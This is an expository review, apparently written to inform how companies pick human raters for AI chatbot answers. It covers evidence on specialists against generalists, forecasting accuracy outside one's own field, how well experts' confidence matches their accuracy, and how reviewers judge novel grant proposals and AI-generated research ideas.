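If specialists tend to interpret cases in terms of their own field, a generalist may be the better judge of a case that doesn't clearly belong to any field. Scott and Campbell argue this for patients with several interacting illnesses. In their account, a specialist who can't explain the symptoms guesses which organ is causing them and refers the patient to another specialist, who may then give too much weight to signs of the diseases they know best. The patient can go through several rounds of tests without getting a diagnosis.

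The evidence for generalists is mostly about efficiency. In Cleveland, patients left the hospital sooner under general internists than under subspecialists working outside their field. *A look at how specialty can affect physician performance*, in Today's Hospitalist, describes a study in which general internists also used fewer resources than specialists when treating general medical patients. The lead researcher, Parekh, cautioned that the study included few subspecialists, and thought that experience with such patients was the main factor. If so, generalists may have no special talent for unfamiliar cases, only more practice with a mix of ordinary illnesses.

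Their advantage disappears when a case clearly belongs to a specialty. Dermatologists looking at dark skin still did far better than primary care physicians looking at light skin. In a Swiss emergency department, the odds that a patient's diagnosis would change by discharge were 70% lower if a specialist had been involved, according to *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*. But supervisors chose when to call a specialist, so the patients may have differed from the start. Later doctors may also be reluctant to overrule a specialist, so a wrong diagnosis could go unchanged.

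The choice of physician seems to matter more for some tasks than for others. In *Who should see the patient?*, Atkinson and Saghafian (2023) asked medical experts whether a generalist or a specialist should treat each of many conditions, then examined more than 4,700 stays at a children's hospital. Patients with well-defined conditions had shorter and cheaper stays when the hospital went against the experts' preference. For highly complex conditions, going against it did harm or brought no clear benefit. The experts agreed completely on who should be in charge for only 5.3% of the stays. A company that wants to send each question to a rater from the right field may also find it hard to decide which field is right.

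### What to expect from raters with the same training

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers to a user who describes swollen legs and breathlessness. One attributes the symptoms to the kidneys, and the other correctly attributes them to the heart. A kidney specialist rating these answers may favor the first, for the reasons that Hashem, Chi and Friedman's experiment suggests. Other kidney specialists would probably do the same, because they learned from similar patients. The company may then take their agreement as a sign of reliability, even though they all made the same error.

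The pull could be weaker for raters than for physicians making a diagnosis. A written answer can remind the rater of a disease they wouldn't have thought of, and if neither answer mentions the rater's own field, the rater has nothing familiar to favor. Physicians in the experiments above did not choose between two written answers, so the size of the effect in rating work is unknown.

Raters from several specialties would be less likely to share the same bias, and disagreement between specialties would reveal a problem that agreement within one specialty can hide. But some clues mislead physicians in more than one specialty. In the history of the frail patient that Hertwig and colleagues used, 59 of the 112 physicians thought the crucial clue was a rapid decline over the previous two weeks, and only four of those 59 reached the right diagnosis. The better clue was a slow decline over 30 years.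 The largest specialty in the study had 50 members, so the 59 must have come from at least two specialties.

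## Do forecasters lose accuracy when they leave their own field?

People who predict political events or the results of experiments usually do about as well outside their own field as inside it. The main reason seems to be that specialists in these studies had little advantage in their own field. That isn't true of every kind of judgment, so companies can't assume from these results that their raters will judge unfamiliar answers as well as familiar ones.

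### Political experts and dilettantes

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Over nearly 20 years, Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among them by how likely each seemed, and Tetlock later scored the forecasts for calibration and discrimination.

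Tetlock found that experts forecasting outside their own field, whom he calls dilettantes, did about as well as specialists. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than both groups, so knowing something about world affairs clearly helped, but specializing in the topic added little. The specialists barely beat a strategy of giving each of three possible outcomes a one-third probability, and they did worse than simple rules that assume recent trends will continue.

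Specialist knowledge may have done some harm as well as good. LeCompte, in a review also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, notes that specialists overestimated the chances of change and of rare events even more than dilettantes did. Someone who knows a country well can think of many ways its government could fall, and Tetlock found that imagining a scenario makes it seem more likely, especially to experts.

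The choice of questions also matters. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on the website Econlib (2005) that Tetlock left out questions specialists would consider dumb, including those on which they already agree. Specialists might have answered these more accurately than dilettantes. Tetlock's result is therefore best read as applying to questions still open within a field.

Thinking style affected accuracy more than specialty did. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's term "hedgehogs" for people who explain everything with one big idea, and "foxes" for people who combine many small ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, both inside and outside their specialties. After a wrong forecast, foxes adjusted their confidence by 59% of the amount required by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, while hedgehogs adjusted theirs by only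 19%. If the evidence should have lowered someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have gone down to about 62% and a typical hedgehog to 74%. When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs adjusted their confidence by 80% of the required amount. Hedgehogs' long-range forecasts within their own specialties were notably poor.

However, foxes can be too open to possibilities. Tetlock took the question of whether Canada would break up and split it into many detailed scenarios. The experts' probabilities for these scenarios added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%. After the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 100%, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

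### Predicting the results of experiments

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) tested forecasters in a more orderly setting than wars and elections, which are hard for anyone to predict. Nearly 10,000 online workers did the same simple task under 18 conditions, which differed in how the instructions tried to motivate them, for example with money or by comparing them with their peers. The researchers told 208 economists and psychologists how much work people had done under three of the conditions and asked them to predict the results for the other 15.

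Academic rank, citations, field and experience with the online platform were not associated with more accurate forecasts. Doctoral students did at least as well as professors. DellaVigna and Pope also found that experts were no more accurate about conditions related to their own publications than about the rest, after adjusting for how hard each condition was to predict. This comparison is close to the two-way test described earlier for cardiologists and kidney specialists, because it accounts for both the person's general skill and the difficulty of the question.

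Undergraduates, business students and online workers made larger errors than the experts, but they were just as good at ranking the 15 conditions. In each group, a typical person's ranking correlated at about 0.4 with the true one. Many non-experts misjudged how much work people do in general, but an error that shifts every estimate equally doesn't change the order. Raters who compare two answers also need only the order, but an error that favors one answer can still mislead them.

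DellaVigna and Pope studied only one task, but DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found a similar result in a much larger data set. Their paper, *Forecasting Social Science*, covers 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results by then. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the project's field did not improve accuracy. Forecasters who did well on one study also tended to do well on others, which suggests that some people are better at forecasting in general.

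One forecasting tournament found a small benefit from specializing. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), teams of social scientists predicted monthly trends in the United States, such as life satisfaction and political polarization. Teams with a member who had published on the topic were more accurate, but having such a member explained only about 0.7% of the variation in accuracy that other factors left unexplained. Teams also chose their own topics, so those with publications may have differed in other ways. Overall, the social scientists were no more accurate than 802 members of the public, although they did better on four of the 12 topics.

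### Why averages beat most individuals

In DellaVigna and Pope's study, averaging several experts' forecasts improved accuracy much more than trying to pick the right expert. An individual expert's forecasts missed the true results by 8% on average. The average of all the experts' forecasts missed by 5% and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts.

Averaging reduces random error but not shared error. Suppose that all forecasters share an error b, and that each also has an independent random error with standard deviation s. The expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is:

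b² + s²/n

As a rough illustration, if the shared error is 5 and one forecaster's typical total error is 8, then s² is 64 − 25 = 39, and the average of five forecasts has a typical error of √(25 + 39/5), or about 5.7. Averaging five forecasts therefore achieves most of the possible improvement, and averaging even a thousand can't reduce the error below 5. DellaVigna and Pope also found a large improvement from averaging just five experts' forecasts.

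Averaging forecasts helped Tetlock's hedgehogs more than his foxes. The hedgehogs' average forecast beat about 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs made more extreme errors, but because they believed in different big ideas, many of those errors canceled out. A panel of hedgehogs with the same big idea would presumably gain much less from averaging.

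Errors that forecasters share need a different remedy. Because the forecasters in their data overestimated the treatments' effects on average, DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts as well as giving more weight to people with better records. Shrinking is possible only because the true results eventually show which way forecasters tend to err.

### When experts clearly beat the public

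Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, surveyed 127 economics professors and about 6,200 other adults in Germany. Both groups predicted the results of an experiment on attitudes to school spending. Some participants in the experiment said whether spending should rise without being given any information. Others first learned how much the country spends per student, and the rest could click a link to find out. The table compares the share who wanted higher spending with the average predictions of the economists and of the 1,024 adults who predicted without extra help or incentives.

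| Participants in the experiment | Actual support | Economists' prediction | Public's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received no information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Learned the spending figure | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could click to see the figure | 72% | 53% | 40% |

The economists' predictions were closer than the public's in every row. The economists also expected, correctly, that an optional link would change opinions less than giving people the figure. But the public better predicted the size of the link's effect. The link lowered support by five points, while the public predicted a drop of seven and the economists predicted 12.

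Economists who specialized in education made almost the same predictions as other economists. Only about 8% of the professors, or around ten people, had published on education, so the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit. But the result is consistent with DellaVigna and Pope's. The economists' advantage may have come partly from how they approached the problem. Among those who explained their method, 48% of economists said they used reasoning, while 57% of the public said they relied on gut feeling.

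The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a similar pattern in a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, experts answering in their own field were about as accurate as "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Educated members of the public were much less accurate than either group.

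AI was an exception. On four tests of AI progress, the experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems actually achieved, while the superforecasters had assigned 9.7%. Both groups underestimated progress, and four related questions are not much evidence, but specialists may have an advantage when a field changes so fast that past trends are a poor guide.

### Cancer doctors with trials and with patients

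Physicians can lack an advantage even in their own field. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists to estimate the chances of success for five trials each, all within their subspecialties. Their average estimate was 34%, fairly close to the 40% of trials that met their main goal. But they could hardly tell which trials would succeed. Given one successful and one unsuccessful trial, they would give the successful one the higher probability about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

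The oncologists' average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Pooling their forecasts improved the score to 0.25, but the pooled forecasts still didn't separate the successful trials from the others. Averaging probably helped by making extreme forecasts more moderate, but it couldn't add knowledge that none of the oncologists had.

One likely reason is that researchers run trials when they don't yet know whether a treatment works. Much of the evidence that might help an oncologist has already gone into the decision to run the trial.

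Oncologists predict how long their own patients will live much better than they predict cancer trials. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, a study of 102 people with incurable cancer, the correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.60. The predictions were still imprecise, but a patient's condition gives a doctor information about survival, and oncologists see many such patients. An oncologist predicting survival for heart patients would probably lose some accuracy. Switching from cancer trials to heart trials would make little difference, because oncologists predict cancer trials with almost no accuracy to begin with.

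### What there is to lose

People who leave their field lose at most the accuracy that their knowledge of it gave them. How much accuracy that knowledge adds depends on environment validity, meaning how well the available cues predict the outcome. This explains why dermatologists were much better than primary care doctors at identifying skin diseases, while specialists in Tetlock's study were no better than dilettantes.

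Validity limits how large this advantage can be, but specialists may not reach that limit. Simple rules beat Tetlock's experts, so the experts failed to use some patterns. The same may be true of the cancer trials. An algorithm trained on past success rates had a Brier score of 0.19, while forecasting 40% for every trial would have scored 0.24. There were few trials, so luck may have played a part. But specialists can easily miss such patterns if feedback comes years later or not at all.

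Specialists also gain no advantage from knowledge that outsiders share. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, the experts' average forecast correlated 0.77 with the results, so the results were fairly predictable. Specialty still made no difference to accuracy, perhaps because a general understanding of what motivates people was enough.

Experts still did much better than Tetlock's undergraduates and Grewenig and colleagues' households, so education, general knowledge and careful reasoning seem to matter a good deal. These abilities carry over to neighboring fields, which is partly why experts did as well there as in their own. The forecasting studies don't show that a kidney specialist can choose the dose for a heart-valve patient as well as a cardiologist, who has learned from many such patients.

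### Specialists or skilled generalists as raters

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI, argues that experts are irreplaceable in the areas where evaluation matters most, but acknowledges that expertise tends to break down in long-range political prediction. The forecasting results support a narrower policy of paying for specialists when a task has cues that they have learned and others haven't, as in judging whether a drug dose is safe or finding a flaw in a legal contract. If two chatbot answers differ mainly in their predictions of whether a new drug will succeed in its trial, several careful generalists may rate them as well as a specialist would.

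Job titles and reputations are a poor way to find those generalists. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, highly cited experts were, if anything, less accurate than their colleagues, although the experts had expected them to be more accurate. Accuracy on a single simple condition was a better predictor of accuracy on the others, especially among non-experts. DellaVigna and Pope combined such results with measures of effort and confidence to pick out the best fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students. On forecasts not used in the selection, this group was 15% more accurate than the academic experts.

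A company could give specialists and generalists the same test items and see whether the specialists do better. They might do better on only some parts of an answer. For example, if a chatbot gives advice about retirement savings, a tax accountant can check what it says about tax rules, but probably has no advantage in judging its prediction about share prices.

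## Does an expert's confidence fall when accuracy falls?

In most studies, experts' confidence falls on cases where they are less accurate, but by much less than their accuracy. Their confident answers still tend to be right more often than their hesitant ones. Asking raters how sure they are could therefore help a company decide which judgments to set aside, though less than it would if raters reliably noticed when they were out of their depth.

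In one experiment, 118 general internists from across the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. They received the information in stages, and at each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They were right on 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If a rating of 6.4 means a 64% chance of being right, they overestimated their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones.

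The internists asked for more reference material on the harder cases, so they had some sense of the difficulty. But more confident physicians asked for fewer of the additional tests that could have corrected a wrong diagnosis. The experiment varied the difficulty of the cases, not their field, so it doesn't show whether a kidney specialist's confidence would fall on a question about the heart.

*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* found a similar pattern across seven cases. Participants' accuracy fell from 69.8% on the easiest case to 34.9% on the hardest, while their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10. Across all seven, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.66. Confidence therefore roughly indicated which cases were harder, but not how much harder.

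### Knowing when to ask for help

*Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) compared 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. The researchers wrote 36 difficult cases and gave each participant nine. A participant's list of diagnoses counted as correct if it included the true one. The researchers measured confidence by asking participants how likely they were to seek help with the case.

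*You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005) reports each group's accuracy and how often confidence matched correctness. The other figures in this table follow from those numbers and are approximate, especially for the students.

| Group | Correct overall | Correct when confident | Correct when not confident | Share of wrong diagnoses made confidently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
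| Students | 26% | 63% | 19% | 7% |
| Residents | 44% | 59% | 35% | 27% |
| Faculty | 50% | 68% | 38% | 26% |

Confidence was informative in every group, but far from reliable. When faculty were wrong, they were confident about a quarter of the time. Students were wrong much more often, but were rarely confident when wrong. Friedman attributes this to the cases being so far beyond the students that they knew it. This fits the earlier suggestion that a case obviously outside someone's expertise may be safer than one that looks familiar.

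Residents and faculty were underconfident more often than overconfident, unlike the internists in the first experiment. The measure may be part of the reason, because a careful physician might want a second opinion on a diagnosis that is probably right, and Friedman and colleagues would count that as a lack of confidence.

The wider medical literature is also mixed. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analyzed calibration. It found little evidence that clinicians' confidence matched their accuracy, whatever their experience. Clinicians were overconfident in some studies and underconfident in others. The review did not assess the quality of the studies, so it is better evidence that poor calibration is common than of how large the problem is.

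In some of these studies, experienced clinicians seemed better at recognizing complex cases and adjusting their confidence to them. But experience can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. Aiyer and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a clinician gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. In one study they cite, clinicians became more confident after receiving extra patient information that had no diagnostic value. A long chatbot answer might also make a rater more confident, even if the extra detail doesn't help show whether the answer is right.

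### The hard–easy effect and the statistical objection

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. In the usual experiment, people choose between two answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more people, and state their confidence from 50% to 100%. Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the share of answers they get right. It is typically positive when they get fewer than about 75% of the questions right and negative when they get more right.

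Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of this effect is a statistical artifact, caused partly by the limits of the confidence scale. If people get half of the questions right, their average confidence can't be below 50%, so any error in reporting it makes them look overconfident. If they get every question right, the same kind of error can only make them look underconfident.

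Chance has a similar effect, because researchers use accuracy both to sort the questions into hard and easy and to calculate overconfidence. Suppose a person's true accuracy and average confidence are both 75% on each of four sets of questions. By luck, the person gets 80% right on two sets and 70% on the other two. The first two sets look easy and the person seems underconfident on them by five points, while the other two look hard and the person seems overconfident by five points, even though all four sets are equally hard and the person is perfectly calibrated.

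When Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies with two-choice general knowledge questions and corrected for these two problems, the hard–easy effect almost disappeared. They also found that people were less well calibrated when researchers had picked the questions than when the questions were a representative sample of a subject, and the difference in difficulty didn't fully explain this. Someone who picks questions by hand may favor those with surprising answers, and people whose confidence is reasonable for ordinary questions will be overconfident on those.

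Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, accept that random error can produce much, but not all, of the observed miscalibration. Juslin and colleagues describe one version of the effect as more genuine. If people's confidence is only loosely related to their accuracy, they will be too confident on the subjects where they do worst, and will be again when researchers repeat the test. Juslin and colleagues doubt that this reflects a bias in how people think. Either way, it is a problem for a company that uses raters' confidence, because that confidence will be too high on the hardest material.

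This objection applies less to the experiment with the internists than to most. The confidence scale started at 0, so physicians could have given much lower ratings. The researchers used earlier validation to classify the cases as easier or harder, and luck can't plausibly explain a 49-point drop in accuracy. But they used only two hard cases, which may have been more misleading than the hard cases physicians usually see. The 58-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how overconfident physicians are in their daily work.

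The confidence scale matters more in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, where medical students were more overconfident than residents or qualified dermatologists. Participants could not state a confidence below 33%, so students who were mostly guessing had little room to be underconfident. These students may also have been less aware of their limits than Friedman's students, because recognizing a diagnosis feels easier than coming up with one. If that is the reason, people who rate AI outputs may have the same problem, because they choose between answers that someone else has written.

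### Where experts are well calibrated

Some experts are very good at judging their own chances of being right. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, cites a 1987 study by Gideon Keren in which expert bridge players were well calibrated in predicting how many tricks they would win. American weather forecasters are another well-known example.

Bolger's conditions for good calibration resemble Kahneman and Klein's for intuition, but Bolger adds that the judge must have practice in stating probabilities. Weather forecasting and bridge meet all of these conditions. Knowing the subject isn't enough by itself. Weather forecasters in a 1971 study were as overconfident as novices, whereas American forecasters, who have to state probabilities as part of their job, became better calibrated over the years.

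Even with this practice, forecasters learn less about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 50 days, when the true chance is 50%. It will rain on about 25 days instead of the expected 35, and the forecaster can see the mistake. Now suppose the forecaster gives a 2% chance of a tornado on 50 days, when the true chance is 1%. The chance of seeing no tornado is 61%, but it would be 36% even if the forecast were right, so the forecaster could be wrong by a factor of two for years without finding out. A rater who only occasionally sees a certain type of output has the same problem, even if someone reveals the right answer each time.

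Seeing many cases isn't enough for good calibration either. *Calibration of probability assessments by professional blackjack dealers* (Wagenaar and Keren, 1985) compared dealers with statisticians and lay people. Dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet neither they nor the statisticians were better calibrated than lay people when judging how often certain hands occur. One suggested explanation, reported by Wright and colleagues, is that dealers had no reason to pay attention to these outcomes. The statisticians knew the mathematics but may not have realized that it applied to the task, much as the basketball experts failed to see that the marble puzzle resembled a playoff series.

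Good calibration can therefore be limited to the tasks an expert is skilled at. Bolger cites one study in which physicians diagnosing heart disease were well calibrated, and another in which they did worse than someone who gave every patient the same probability. But people can become well calibrated across a wide range of questions. In a three-year tournament on world events, thousands of forecasters were only about three percentage points overconfident on average. They answered clearly worded questions whose outcomes became known, and some received training. Raters of AI outputs often lack these advantages.

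### When feeling expert raises confidence

People who know a subject well are usually right to be more confident about it, but the extra confidence can extend to their mistakes. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong, so a company can't rely on experts to express doubt about their errors.

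Overclaiming is a more extreme case, in which people claim to know things that don't exist. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how familiar they were with a list of terms, some of them made up. People who thought they knew a lot about a subject were more likely to say they knew its made-up terms. Warning them that some terms were fake didn't remove this link. In another experiment, making people feel more knowledgeable about geography led them to claim to know more places that don't exist.

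This matters for raters because chatbots sometimes invent things such as drug interactions and court cases. A lawyer who reads about an invented case may vaguely feel they have seen it before. Someone with no legal training has less reason to trust that feeling and might look the case up. But these experiments measured claims of familiarity, not choices between two answers, so it is unclear how often overclaiming would change a rating.

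*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* comes closer to testing professionals outside their field. Clinicians answered questions about vaccine efficacy, p-values and what a positive test result means. They did poorly but were confident in both their right and wrong answers. Clinicians see such numbers in medical research, so the questions may feel like part of their own field. To separate the effect of an unfamiliar field from the effect of hard questions, a study would also need to measure the same clinicians' confidence on equally hard medical questions.

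In data on 100 social science projects, DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters were less accurate. The UCLA Anderson Review quotes a related finding from the Forecasting Collaborative's research that forecasters who had published on the topic were more accurate, but more confident forecasters were not. A company that gives more weight to the raters who sound most confident could therefore make its data worse.

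However, this may be a difference between people, with little bearing on what confidence means within one person's answers. A comment that DellaVigna (2025) reposted on social media attributes the negative relationship to a subset of persistently overconfident forecasters. Consider two raters:

| Rater | Stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 65% |
| First | 85% | 55% |
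| Second | 75% | 80% |
| Second | 65% | 70% |

Across both raters' answers, the more confident ones are less accurate. But each rater is right 10 percentage points more often when more confident than usual. A company could still learn something from a rater's confidence in an answer by comparing it with that rater's confidence in other answers.

### How far a company can rely on a rater's confidence

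Several medical studies suggest that people are more confident in their answers when they are right. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, residents' confidence was 0.89 standard deviations higher for correct diagnoses than for incorrect ones. In *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, 206 residents answered 13 questions each. They got 90.8% right when they said they were confident and 63.3% when they didn't, but half of them made at least one confident mistake. The questions were fairly easy, with 80.9% answered correctly overall, and all came from a field the residents were training in. Their confidence might be less informative on harder questions or in less familiar fields.

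Evaluators can check whether raters' confidence predicts their accuracy by giving them test items about as far from their field as the real work, asking how confident they are in each answer, and comparing their accuracy on confident and hesitant answers. Testing a kidney specialist on kidney questions wouldn't be enough if the real work involves heart valves, because the same confidence may be a much weaker sign of accuracy there.

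Testing whether a rater is more accurate when confident takes a fair number of items. Suppose a rater is right on 80% of 50 confident answers and 60% of 50 hesitant ones. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so even 100 items barely show that this rater's confidence is related to accuracy. A company could pool results from raters with similar training to learn about the group, but that would hide individuals who are persistently overconfident.

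Until a company has run this test, a rater's doubt is more useful than their certainty. Faculty in Friedman and colleagues' study were right only 38% of the time when they wanted help, so there was good reason to act on their requests. But they were wrong about a third of the time when they felt they didn't need it. If several raters with the same training are all confident, that is only a little more reassuring, because they may share an error. When an output is new to everyone, the company may have no similar test items to check whether the raters' confidence predicts their accuracy.

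## How well do experts judge new ideas and unusual research?

Scientists who review grant proposals often judge work that nobody has tried before. They may know the field well, but they can't have seen how similar projects turned out. Their scores show how experts react to unfamiliar work, although it is often hard to check whether the scores were right.

### Reviewers close to the work

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. Researchers had submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 accomplished scientists from the school scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

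The researchers measured closeness by comparing each proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, with the closest evaluators scoring a proposal about one point lower than the most distant ones (0.86 or 1.10, depending on the statistical controls). That gap is large, since scores had a standard deviation of only 1.7 after the researchers removed differences between proposals and between evaluators. Random assignment makes it likely that closeness caused the gap.

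Of the explanations Boudreau and colleagues considered, the best fit is that specialists notice more in a proposal, and that much of what they notice is flaws. Distant evaluators' scores had a higher average but the same scatter, whereas less knowledge alone should have widened the scatter around the same average. Scores also rose steadily with distance, for senior and junior evaluators alike. If evaluators had been promoting their own area or blocking competitors, they should have reacted most strongly to the closest proposals, or to those that were both close and novel. The experiment didn't measure the proposals' true quality, so it can't show directly that the harsher scores were more accurate.

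When a rater compares two answers, this harshness causes trouble mainly if only one of them touches the rater's field. The kidney specialist might find three flaws in an answer about kidneys and none in an answer about the heart, then choose the heart answer because they can't see its flaws. Physicians making diagnoses leaned toward their own specialty, which would be the opposite error, so a company can't assume it knows which way a rater will err.

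Grant reviewers can also favor work in their own area. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found this at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees of scientists decide which medical research deserves funding. However, those reviewers were also better informed about the quality of that work.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. Permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones. Because better scientists get more citations, Li compared applicants cited by the same total number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members. In Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. Li could also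 estimate the quality of rejected applications, because many laboratories apply with nearly finished research and publish it even without the grant.

The benefit of closely linked reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Excluding these reviewers would have lowered the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

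The two studies may have found opposite effects because they measured different kinds of closeness. Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were, had cited them, and discussed the applications openly. Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators worked alone and saw no names. People who rate anonymous chatbot answers are more like the second group, so they may be more likely to judge familiar material too harshly than too kindly.

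### Which reviewers can predict success

*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) compares reviewers' scores with what projects later achieved. It covers 16,636 evaluations by 72 reviewers for the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. The researchers used a language model to measure how closely each proposal resembled the reviewer's earlier papers, and counted the closest quarter of reviewer-proposal pairs as expert evaluations. They followed the funded projects for at least five years.

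Only the experts' scores reliably predicted a project's later publications and citations. A score one step worse on a five-step ranking went with about 18% fewer publications and about 46% fewer citations. Franzoni and colleagues report these drops as 20% and 63%, but those figures are differences in logarithms. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions but did not predict results any better.

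In forecasts of social science experiments, by contrast, specialty made no difference to accuracy. Biomedical proposals may contain more technical details that only a specialist can assess.

Franzoni and colleagues also conclude that experts' low scores are accurate but their high scores are often too optimistic. The evidence for this is weaker. Experts gave a score in the bottom two of the five steps in only 14 of the 2,495 evaluations of funded projects. The measure of error can also make accurate reviewers look too optimistic, because it compares a proposal's rank among all applications with the project's rank among funded ones. Suppose a reviewer correctly gives the top score to the best fifth of applications, and only those win funding. When the researchers later rank these projects against each other, the projects spread evenly across all five steps, so the reviewer's average error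 is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 2 steps. Among reviewers who gave top scores, experts had an average error of 2.1 to 2.3 steps, depending on the outcome, and others had an average error of 2.0 to 2.1. Much of the apparent optimism could therefore come from the measure, although that wouldn't explain why experts did slightly worse than other reviewers.

Foundation staff chose the reviewers partly for their expertise, so experts may have received proposals that were easier to predict. A randomized trial could rule this out. Franzoni (2025) registered one, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, in December 2025. In the trial, biomedical scientists predict the results of a proposed project, randomly assigned to be either close to their own work or further from it. Franzoni planned to collect at least 490 evaluations. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026),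 in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, expected the trial to run until mid-March 2026, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

### The penalty for novelty

A proposal can be far from one reviewer's work but routine for another. Boudreau and colleagues therefore measured novelty separately, as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. After statistical adjustments, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. A little novelty raised scores, but the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth.

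This result is less secure than the one about closeness, because nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random. The researchers instead adjusted for each proposal's topics, length and references, and for its author's publication record. They had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 pairs, covering at most 72 proposals. Without the adjustments, the penalty was just 0.25 points, which could easily be due to chance. They note that adding more controls to their main analysis changed little. Even so, the size of the penalty depends heavily on whether the original adjustments were right.

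Lower scores for very novel research may be correct if such research fails more often. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They prefer the explanation that experts misunderstand new ideas by applying old knowledge to them, but they couldn't test it against the projects' results.

The board game Go offers an example with a clear outcome. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Move 37 of the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, said afterwards that the program had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

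But people remember move 37 because it turned out well. In the fourth game, after Lee played a surprising move, AlphaGo made several strange moves that really were mistakes, and it lost. Someone who had learned from move 37 to trust the program's odd moves would have misjudged these.

### AI research ideas before and after a test

Reviewers can also give too much credit for novelty. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 79 researchers to review ideas for new ways of prompting language models, without telling them which ideas came from people and which came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. The human ideas may not have been the writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot.

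Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with those for feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half rated best and worst, the halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement on the same measure was 72% for full papers at a major AI conference, where reviewers could see experimental results.

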